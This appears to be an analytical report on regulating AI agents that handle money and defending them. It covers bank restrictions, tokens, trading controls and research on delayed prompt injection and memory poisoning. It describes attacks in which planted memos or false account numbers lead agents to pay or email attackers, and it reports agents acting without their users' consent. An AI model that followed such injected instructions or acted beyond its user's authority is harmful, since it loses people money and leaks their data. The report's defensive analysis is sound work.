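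Industry groups broadly welcomed the draft. GFMA's *Response to Consultation*, submitted on 21 July by the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked the Board to preserve a "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" approach (GFMA (2026)). Both it and IIF's *Response to Consultation*, from the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents banks and insurers, welcomed the Board's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks. The final report kept the voluntary form that GFMA wanted. However, its advice on approval triggers is written for one technology, which suggests that the Board found technology-neutral principles insufficient for agents.

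Voluntary advice may still affect how regulators judge firms and managers. The law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors in many countries, and Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised firms to compare their governance with the 12 practices. The FSB's report can also help to define the binding UK duty to take "reasonable steps", because a manager who had ignored a widely known recommendation on approval triggers might struggle to show that they had met it.

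### The alternative of writing rules for AI

The European Union regulates AI directly through its AI Act. According to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, the Act sets prescriptive duties for "high-risk" systems, whereas the US leans towards guidance for each sector. In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent that approves personal loans could therefore fall under these duties, but an agent that only trades shares or pays invoices is not on the list.

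The Act's timetable supports the argument that general rules adapt faster. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, with the duties on these uses due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those duties until December 2027 at the latest. By contrast, the FCA published its guidance on agents about six months after Robinhood first opened accounts to them.

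Prescriptive law, where it applies, has the advantage of making duties explicit. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, and specifically mentions the poisoning of training data. A lender in the EU would therefore not need to infer from a general duty of care that it must guard against manipulation. But the reference to training data also shows how quickly details age, because delayed manipulation poisons what an agent stores after training.

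In the US, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, treats its rules as technology-neutral and applies them to AI. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned brokers about agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or follow chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. US banking regulators have been less consistent, since their current guidance on model risk does not cover agents.

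### Agents that no regulated firm controls

The argument from responsibility is strong when a bank runs its own agent but much weaker when a customer brings one. Robinhood is a regulated broker, but it leaves customers responsible for the outside agents they connect. The agent's memory may then be held by a technology company that no financial regulator has authorised, and only the customer has a duty to check that memory.

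The FCA expects financial firms to work out how they will recognise an AI agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Albu reports that firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The FCA has left that decision to each firm, so two banks could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

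Technology companies may need authorisation if their agents provide payment services, credit broking or financial advice, whatever the companies call themselves. Parliament, not the FCA, sets this boundary. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the priority was to use existing powers to the full. But Legal 500 reports that he also thought the boundary for AI and advice may eventually have to move, because tools that give general information without individual recommendations are currently outside regulation.

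UK payment law raises a further problem because its rules for checking consent were designed for people. A payment generally counts as authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the household bills, and a false entry in the agent's memory causes it to send the electricity payment to a thief. The customer agreed to the agent, the bill and the amount, but not to the recipient. The bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment by delegating it, and the customer could dispute that. The FCA plans to develop a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority with the industry, other regulators and AI companies, which suggests that it considers the existing rules incomplete.

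The argument also does not cover ordinary companies. The company in the supplier example is not a financial firm, so neither the senior managers regime nor the Financial Stability Board's practices apply to its accounts department. Its bank receives a valid instruction from the right customer. Some existing protections would still help, such as the UK's Confirmation of Payee service, which compares the name entered for a payment with the name on the receiving account. This check works whether a person or an agent was deceived, as long as the agent stops when the names do not match.

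How much these gaps matter depends on who ends up running the agents. Legal 500 reports that in a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Existing duties fit those agents well. The Mills Review describes a future in which customers mainly advise their agents and approve what they do. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the review treats agentic finance as a significant development for 2030 and beyond, but Robinhood's customers can already switch off approvals for their agents' actions.

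## The case for restricting what agents may do with money

Supporters of tighter limits assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent. Filters and training may make this rarer, but nobody can know in advance which false email will work. A bank can, however, decide how much money an agent can send and to whom.

Such a limit only helps if the model can't change it. A customer might tell an agent never to pay more than $1,000, but the model reads that rule in the same stream of text as an attacker's email and may ignore the rule. If the bank's server rejects any payment over $1,000 from the agent, the email can't change the limit, because the server never reads it.

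### Three levels of authority

Most of the arrangements now on offer give agents one of three levels of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do | Example | What a deceived agent could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read only | See balances and transactions | Citigroup's links to approved data services | Give bad advice, or pass private data to an outsider |
| Propose for approval | Prepare a trade or payment that a person must confirm | Interactive Brokers' link to Claude | Get a wrong payment past a person who doesn't spot the error |
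| Execute within limits | Act alone, up to a set amount or in a set account | Robinhood's separate accounts for agents | Lose whatever the limits allow |

The levels apply to individual tools, so one agent can have several levels. It might read every account, move up to $500 a day between the customer's own accounts, and ask before paying anyone else. Reading is the safest of these but still carries some risk, because an agent that can see a customer's whole financial history and send emails could leak that history without moving any money.

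### The banks' restrictions of October 2026

Large US banks tightened their limits on customers' agents in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), the immediate trigger appears to have been Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched several weeks earlier. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not admit "just any outside agents". Charles Schwab and Citigroup made similar announcements within days.

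On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios that major banks were detecting unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Some appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, and one said the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, although its spokesperson said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms.

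The details are less alarming than the headlines. Mills later explained, in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were largely doing what customers had asked, using passwords the customers had shared in violation of the banks' terms. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Reuters separately confirmed the restrictions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither Reuters nor Axios had confirmed any customer losses. Schwab was blocking only 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, according to the National Law Review. The episode is good evidence that banks often can't tell who is operating an account, but not that anyone had manipulated the agents.

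The banks also differ in how they restrict agents. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab refuse agents that log in as the customer, though JPMorgan and Citigroup let customers share read-only data through approved services, and Schwab is building its own connection. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Morgan Stanley is more open to business clients' agents. In June it disclosed plans to let them pull data directly from its systems for managing employee share plans, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

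Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, though the bank did not block agents outright. JPMorgan, which does block agents, will adopt similar terms from January 2027. Such terms limit the bank's liability but not what the agent can do. If a false entry in an agent's memory led it to send a customer's rent to a thief, the terms would not stop the payment, and they would weaken the customer's claim to get the money back. The National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

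Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move households' cash from current accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports that Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea of such an exodus "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online. The security argument doesn't depend on the banks' motives, but it applies equally to the assistants that JPMorgan and Schwab are building, because an attacker's email could deceive those too.

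### Why a token is safer than a password

Muse can reach a customer's bank data through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Customers either give Plaid their bank login or grant access through the bank's own portal, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), and this choice greatly affects security.

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. The National Law Review points out that it has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. Sharing a password also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to prove that the account holder is the one logging in. To shut the agent out, the customer generally has to change the password, which also cuts off any other service that uses it.

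With a token, the customer logs in at the bank and chooses what to allow. The bank then gives the outside service an unguessable code tied to those permissions and checks it at every request. A token might permit only reading one account for 90 days. The bank can log the agent's activity separately and cancel the token without changing the customer's password.

A narrow token would protect against a delayed attack even if nobody noticed the false information being planted. If an agent with a read-only token saved a false account number in March and tried to pay it in April, the bank would refuse. But the payment would go through if the token allowed payments to anyone. To prevent that, the token would also have to limit who can be paid, for example to suppliers the company had already verified.

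Schwab plans to let outside agents read balances and research over MCP but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* stresses that this restriction comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the protocol. Meta is developing its own protocol, Poppy, to signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would help banks identify agents, but they would still have to decide what those agents may do.

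The legal basis for token access in the US is unsettled. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have required banks to share data with customers' authorised services through dedicated interfaces, but a federal court halted its enforcement and the Bureau is reconsidering it. Until that is resolved, customers whose banks offer no approved connection may keep sharing their passwords with these services.

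### Controls that trading firms already have

Financial regulators have long required limits outside the trading system, because ordinary software can also send disastrous orders. Faulty software nearly destroyed the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. A pre-trade control automatically checks each order before it reaches the market and blocks any that breaches a set limit, whether a bug or an attacker caused it.

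In the US, these checks come from the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit, fall outside appropriate limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. These financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can raise a limit. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them.

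The rule is designed mainly to protect brokers and markets, not to protect customers from bad trades. Suppose a small retail broker sends all its orders through a larger firm. In the SEC staff's view, the larger firm must limit the credit of the small broker, not of the person who placed the order. An agent could lose everything in a $5,000 account without coming near that limit.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard under its main securities law, MiFID II. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets it out in unusual detail. Firms that trade by algorithm must have:

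- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range;
- maximum values and volumes for each order, and a cap on the number of messages sent to the market;
- a throttle that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on;
- a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet been executed;
- real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

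Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and set limits on the number of instruments it trades, its orders, its positions and the venues it uses. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Annual stress tests run the system at twice its highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. These tests would show whether the system can cope with a busy day, but not whether it would treat false news as true.

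ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. But it defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include orders whose timing, price or quantity is determined by a computer, even when a trader authorises them. An investment firm's agent that chose how many shares to sell would therefore probably be covered, even if a person confirmed every sale.

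The briefing also requires firms' limits to include "hard blocks", which a trader can't override or avoid by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms may add "soft blocks", which are warnings at a lower threshold that the trader can dismiss. This distinction suits agents because an agent deceived into attempting a trade might dismiss a warning or split up the order, as a determined trader might.

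The closest traditional safeguard for payments is two-person approval, in which one person prepares a payment and another releases it. RTS 6 has a similar safeguard for trades. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it.

Against a deceived agent, the controls would work roughly as follows:

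| Control | What it would stop | What it would let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | Orders that together exceed the limit | Any losing trade within the limit |
| Price collar | A bid far above the market price | Buying, at the market price, a share the attacker wants to sell |
| Order size limit | An order for 40,000 shares instead of 40 | Selling 40 shares because of a false report |
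| Duplicate check or throttle | The same order sent again and again | One wrong order a week |
| Kill function | Orders still waiting, once someone notices | Trades already completed |
| Two-person approval | A payment that either person recognises as wrong | A regular supplier's invoice with a false account number |

Two-person approval adds protection only if the second person uses different information. In the supplier attack, two approvers who checked the payment against the agent's notes would approve the false account number. A single approver who checked it against the verified supplier file would be more likely to catch it.

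How well limits work also depends on the people who set them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the US brokerage regulator's account of what its examiners find, lists firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels, exempted some types of order from price checks, or had no proper procedure for returning temporarily raised limits to normal. ESMA similarly says that most EU firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices were "not always robust". A $10 million order limit gives a firm little protection if its agent normally trades $10,000 at a time.

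### Software that keep outsiders' text away from decisions

Pre-trade controls check an agent's action after the model has chosen it. Some software designs intervene earlier by preventing untrusted text from determining the action.

The simplest restriction is to build tools that accept fewer kinds of input. A payment tool that took a supplier's name and an invoice number, but not an account number, would force the agent to rely on the account details in the verified supplier file. The agent might still pay the wrong supplier, but the money would go to a business the company knows and could ask for a refund. An attacker would have to get into the supplier file to profit.

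CaMeL, a more general design, divides the work between two models. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and pay.
2. The second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't make it send money.
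3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software checks those origins against a policy, such as a rule that account numbers must come from the verified supplier file.

An instruction in the invoice can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest reduction for stopping a whole class of attacks, though a firm that processes thousands of invoices would notice it.

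The guarantee limits what the agent does with a value but doesn't ensure that the value is true. The second model could still extract a false amount from a forged invoice. The policy also has to be right. If it lets the program take an account number from an attacker's email, the payment goes to the attacker even though every step works as designed. In a delayed attack, the agent's memory would have to retain the record of where the number came from until the payment, perhaps for weeks.

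Trading on news is harder to protect this way because the outsider's text is supposed to affect the decision. A firm could have the second model reduce each article to a rating from one to five, which would keep hidden commands away from the trading tool. But a convincing false report that a chief executive had been arrested would still get the lowest rating, and the agent would sell.

### Whether people catch the errors

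Asking a person to approve each action seems the obvious way to deal with plausible errors. It works if the person checks each action carefully and has the information to see what is wrong.

People tend to stop approving actions one by one as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. This makes sense for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but someone who steps in after a payment may be too late to recover the money.

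Careful reviewers can miss errors as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of doctors trained to use AI. One group received AI advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases and scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose advice had no planted errors scored about 85%. The trial was small and didn't involve payments, but the doctors had only six cases to consider and knew the subject well. An accounts clerk with hundreds of invoices to check would be in a worse position.

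Suppose a clerk approves 400 payments a day and one in 10,000 is false. At 30 seconds each, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the clerk meets a false payment about once every 25 working days. Approving is almost always correct, so the clerk learns that checking is a waste of time. If payments instead need approval only when the payee's bank details have changed, the clerk might get four requests a day and could spend ten minutes on each, long enough to phone the supplier.

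The Financial Stability Board's advice on approval triggers also supports restricting agents, but the software that sends the payment, rather than the agent, should determine whether a trigger applies. An agent that treats a false account number as the one the supplier has always used would not report a change, whereas ordinary software can compare the number with the one used last month.

Trading regulators offer some guidance on preventing careless approvals. ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block require active input, such as retyping the order details. FINRA considers it effective to have staff write down why they released a flagged order and a supervisor review the reasons. Both measures slow approval, so they are practical only if few actions need approval.

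### What restriction costs

Customers can miss out on interest when agents aren't allowed to move their money. A household with $10,000 in an account paying 0.1% earns about $10 a year, but at 3.3% to 5% it would earn $330 to $500. Customers could move the money themselves, as Scharf says, but many evidently don't, and an agent that only gives advice still leaves the transfer to them.

Demand is also growing among enthusiasts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of "AI power users" treated AI as their main tool for managing money. If banks block these customers without offering an alternative, some may try to get round the block or move to a provider with weaker controls. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that banks should support agents that customers have authorised, but he suggested read-only access for banks that want limits and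 described full access with a customer's password as "a different risk category".

Delay can be expensive in trading. If an agent is told to sell on bad news, the price may fall before its owner wakes up and approves the sale. But the delay also gives other people time to discover that the news is false, so the value of waiting depends on how often the agent is right. Most household payments can wait a few hours.

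The best reply to these objections is that an agent with narrow authority can still be useful. An agent that may move cash only between accounts in the customer's own name could earn most of the extra interest but could not pay a thief. The PYMNTS research found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase, so they may not much mind approving new payees. Requiring approval has not prevented large benefits in banks either. In the Financial Stability Board's fraud-detection example, losses fell even though humans approved every rule.

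### What limits cap and what they leave

Limits work best against attacks that need an unusually large payment, a new recipient or many repeated orders. A verified payee list could stop the supplier attack completely. If a trading agent has a separate account and can't borrow, manipulation can make it lose no more than the money in that account.

A cap on each transaction is much weaker than a cap on the total. Even an agent limited to $1,000 a day could lose $30,000 in a month if nobody noticed, so firms need cumulative limits and someone to check the account. In trading, ESMA similarly expects firms to check the combined size of the small orders that make up a large one.

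Limits do little to stop decisions that are wrong but ordinary, such as selling a sound investment after a false report. They also can't prevent harm from inaction. If an attacker persuades an agent that the mortgage has already been paid, the agent sends nothing, so payment controls have nothing to block. An agent that wrongly recommends refusing a loan or an insurance claim also causes harm without moving money.

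A limit on each account also does not cap what many accounts do together. If thousands of customers' agents read the same false post and each sells a few hundred dollars of a small company's shares, the price could fall sharply even if every order passes its checks.

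## Whether resisting an immediate attack means resisting a delayed one

The usual way to test an agent is to show it hostile text and watch what it does next. Four recent experiments suggest that this immediate result is a poor guide to whether the agent stays safe in later sessions, so firms may need to test for delayed manipulation separately. The experiments don't show that delayed attacks are always stronger, and none set out to compare finance with other kinds of work.

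### The same attacks, now and later

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They wrote 474 base cases, each with a harmful aim such as an unauthorised payment, and turned each into four tests, for a total of 1,896. In the direct test, the agent reads the hostile content and can do the harm within a single request. In the other three, it reads the content during one request and can do the harm only during a later one, normally the next. In the meantime, the content stays in the conversation history, a memory entry or a saved procedure. They ran every test on seven models, for 13,272 runs.

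Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable to judge the results, so they used fixed rules. An attack counted only if the agent made the specified tool calls in the right order and with the critical values, such as the attacker's address. The table averages the seven models' success rates:

| Attack | Direct | Conversation history | Saved procedure | Memory | Average of the three delayed tests |
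| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 39.2% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Planted instruction that lacks a detail the agent must get from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 39.0% | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted record | 14.1% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 56.1% |

Direct tests can greatly understate a model's vulnerability to delayed attacks, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show. Attacks with a corrupted record succeeded against it in one of 150 direct cases (0.7%) but in 42.9% of delayed ones. When the attack was stored in the conversation history, GPT-5.4 never carried out a planted instruction, but it used a false fact in 51.3% of cases. This is probably because a corrupted record, unlike a planted instruction, requires no action beyond the one the user asked for.

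Models that resisted direct attacks better also tended to resist delayed ones somewhat better, but the relationship was weak. For corrupted records, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest success rate for direct attacks, at 32.0%, and an average of 44.7% for delayed ones. Qwen3.5-Plus had a direct rate of only 2.7% but a delayed average of 59.6%. A firm choosing between the two on the direct test would have picked the model that was more vulnerable to delayed attacks.

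The user might notice nothing. In the runs with planted instructions, the agents still completed the user's own task 77.9% of the time.

A single failed trigger is also weak evidence of safety. Li and colleagues tried stored attacks again in a new session, and on Qwen3.5-Plus the share of instructions saved to memory that eventually worked rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. The second attempt made little difference for corrupted procedures, because 91.7% had already worked on the first. Corrupted procedures also remained effective over time, with their success rate falling only from 68.5% to 63.1% over 20 interactions.

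### How much of the gap comes from the test

Some features of this experiment probably make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. The agents had standing instructions to review memory at the start of each request, look there for any missing detail, and not ask the user about it. In the tests of corrupted records, the later request omitted one detail by design. A payments agent that could ask "which account?" would have another chance to avoid the error, though it might not ask if its notes already contain an account number.

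The attacks also differed in wording. Li and colleagues refined the delayed attacks on a separate model for up to three rounds but adapted the direct attack from an earlier benchmark. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the delayed attacks being more polished.

In the main experiment, another language model simulated the tools. Li and colleagues ran a further 150 tasks on each of two models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that actually carried out file, database and local web operations. This is closer to real use, but a coding agent has no payee list, spending limit or bank that could refuse a transfer.

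Delayed attacks may fail because an agent can't use its memory properly. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, and the average success rate of corrupted records across the three delayed tests rose from 30.2% on the smallest to 49.2% on the largest. The smallest model used a corrupted memory entry in only 1.3% of cases, probably because it was bad at saving and finding memories. It fell for 88.0% of the attacks placed in the conversation history, where it didn't have to look anything up. A firm that upgrades to a more capable model could therefore see its exposure rise.

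MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, produced a result that partly contradicts the first. They inserted hostile text once, in an agent's first task, and then let the agent carry on with between 2 and 34 more tasks. They ran this with five memory systems, all on the model GPT-5.6-Luna, first with plain attack text and then with text that another model had tuned for each memory system. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack worked at once, the share of all later tasks in which it worked, and the share of runs in which it worked in at least one later task:

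| Memory system | Plain: at once | Plain: per later task | Plain: at least once later | Tuned: at once | Tuned: per later task | Tuned: at least once later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
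| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With plain text, the immediate effect was stronger than the effect on any one later task in all five systems. Tuning the text reversed this, as one would expect, because Yang and colleagues selected it for its later effects. But when they tried the same tuned text on GPT-5.4-mini, the immediate effect was again stronger in every system. With Graphiti on that model, the attack worked immediately in 50.5% of runs but in only 0.3% of later tasks.

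So the immediate test can mislead in both directions. An agent that fails it may still be fairly safe from a delayed attack if its memory system loses the hostile text or doesn't retrieve it. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left that text out.

The table also shows that a low rate per task is limited reassurance for anyone who uses an agent every month. If each of 12 monthly payments had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad payment in a year would be about 63%. The chances aren't independent, though. With plain text, Letta's rates per later task and per run were almost the same (15.3% and 16.7%), so the attack either took hold and affected most later tasks or never worked. Whether a firm's failures would be scattered or clustered like this depends on its memory system, and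 testing the model alone can't reveal it.

### Storage, retrieval and use

A delayed attack has to pass through three stages. The agent must store the false content, retrieve it during a later request, and act on it. The overall chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

where each of the last two terms is the chance of passing that stage given that the attack passed the one before. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three separately on six models. They hid attacks in 700 combinations of a document and an aim, using news articles, legal filings, code, financial transcripts and other sources. In 200 of these the aim was to change what an agent does with its tools. The rest targeted what an assistant says or believes.

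The models differed most in storage. With the memory tools built into the assistants, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories aimed at agents' actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. When a separate program decided what to remember, the figures were 46.5% and 5.5%.

Once the content was in memory, the later request mattered more than the model. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote half of the later requests on topics related to the false memory and half on unrelated ones. For memories aimed at agents' actions, the six models gave these ranges:

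| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent retrieves the false memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| The agent acts on it once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All three stages, with a separate program managing memory | 3–66% | 0–5% |

For Sonnet 4.6, multiplying 5.5% by 94% and 60% gives about 3%. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 82.5% × 95% × 80%, gives about 63%. Sonnet's advantage comes almost entirely from refusing to store the content. If an attacker found wording that got past that refusal, Sonnet would act on the memory in most related tasks, much as the other models do.

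These results give some support to the argument that routine makes financial agents easier to exploit. In the supplier example, the attacker plants a false account number under the supplier's name, and the supplier's next invoice is very closely related to that entry. But an AI travel agent that books the same hotel every month is in the same position. The vulnerability comes from repetition on one topic, which is common in finance but also occurs elsewhere.

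Results also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack by having one model propose wording and another criticise the failures. They compared it with an older attack that hides the content in a fake user review. When the attacks targeted agents' actions, GPT-5.4 stored 3.0% of the older ones and 97.0% of the refined ones. A firm that had tested with only the older attack could reasonably have concluded from its results that its agent was safe.

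They also tried 25 attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory on the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because they used only attacks that had already worked, the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

### When a zero score means the agent had nothing to do

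An agent can also get a perfect score on a test that never requires it to act. Leong (2026) ran a delayed attack over four sessions in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. In the first, the agent reads a fake financial compliance memo with an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an outside auditor, who is really the attacker. Two ordinary sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a project status email. Leong wiped the conversation between sessions, so the instruction could reach the fourth session only through the agent's memory or the documents it could search.

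Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running most of them ten times. Seven sent the attacker an email in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so in some runs. Over 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 often stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. They seemed able to remember a bad instruction without following it.

But the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied nothing to put in it. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 sent no email to anyone in those runs, and GPT-5.6-sol sent one. Leong then changed the final request, supplying three project updates and asking the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4 now included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6, so the earlier zeros did not show resistance. Leong made both changes at once, so it isn't clear whether the updates or the request to send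 mattered more.

Many firms and brokers start with agents that only prepare trades or payments for a person to approve. After a year without a bad payment, they may still know little about what the agents would do without that approval.

The notes each agent saved seem to matter. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs in which memory held a plain instruction to forward emails, and in none of the 23 in which memory held a warning, a note to verify the address first, or nothing about the address. This is only an association, and the numbers are small, but it fits the earlier argument about provenance.

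Leong's earlier results show how easily a small mistake in a test can make agents look safer than they are. In one screening, the hostile document was missing from the files the agents could search, and the attack failed in all 210 runs. In a later version, a programming error made the memory tool save a label instead of the instruction. GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs with the error, but the attack succeeded in all ten runs without it. Anyone testing for delayed attacks therefore needs to confirm that the false content was in memory when the later request arrived.

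A good result for one model may not hold for its successor either. GPT-5 sent the attacker an email in one of ten runs, while GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

### How well defences work

Li and colleagues tested two simple defences on Qwen3.5-Plus, and neither helped much. One was a set of written rules telling the agent to put the current request first and to save information only when the user clearly wanted it saved. The other was a separate guard model that labels suspicious tool results. Averaged over the three attacks and the three places of storage, the attack success rate fell from 37.1% to 32.1% with the rules and to 29.2% with the guard. Both worked better against corrupted records in memory, where the rate fell from 49.3% to 35.3% with the rules and to 28.7% with the guard. Against instructions planted in memory, the rate rose from 35.2% to 42.0% with the rules and to 38.9% with the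 guard.

Their guard was instructed not to flag a result merely for containing account numbers, addresses or similar details, since these are normal data. Without that instruction, a guard would flag almost every invoice. Corrupted records are therefore hard to filter, because a guard following the instruction has no reason to flag a false account number in an otherwise ordinary email.

Leong compared six defences on nine models that anyone can download, using 2,520 attack runs. Seven models gave consistent results when Leong repeated the tests, and on those seven the attack succeeded every time against five of the defences. Two of the five filtered only the user's request, so they never checked documents the agent found by itself. Two others, a small classifier and a small language model, inspected the document but classified it as harmless. The fifth added security rules to the agent's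 instructions, but the agents still followed the stored instruction.

The sixth defence removed the tool that looks up stored memories, and the attack then failed every time on those seven models. But an agent that can't look up what it has learned loses much of the benefit of having a memory. Some other models also bypassed the defence. Mistral Large 3 went back to the original document, read the instruction again and emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. Similarly, in the supplier example, deleting the agent's note about the new account would achieve little if the false email were still in the inbox and the agent searched there for bank details.

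Larger models are better at recognising hostile documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged Leong's fake memo in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten genuine-looking compliance documents. This is encouraging for planted instructions, but all 50 trials used the same attack.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that optimised instructions could almost stop some models from storing false memories. For attacks on agents' actions, the storage rate fell from 97.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 and from 81.0% to 2.5% on Kimi-K2.6. When the attacker was allowed to adapt to the defence, the rate was still only 1.0% on GPT-5.4 but rose to 37.5% on Kimi-K2.6. On some models, a defence tested only against the attack it was designed for may therefore deserve little trust.

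Leong also tested a measure that resembles a payment control. The agent could still look up its memories, but software first removed forwarding instructions and any email address the user had not mentioned in the current message. On three models, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Leong acknowledges that an attacker could probably evade it by disguising the address. The equivalent for payments is to refuse any account number that isn't in a verified file. This would be harder to evade, since a disguised number still would not match the file, and it is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

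### Finance against other settings

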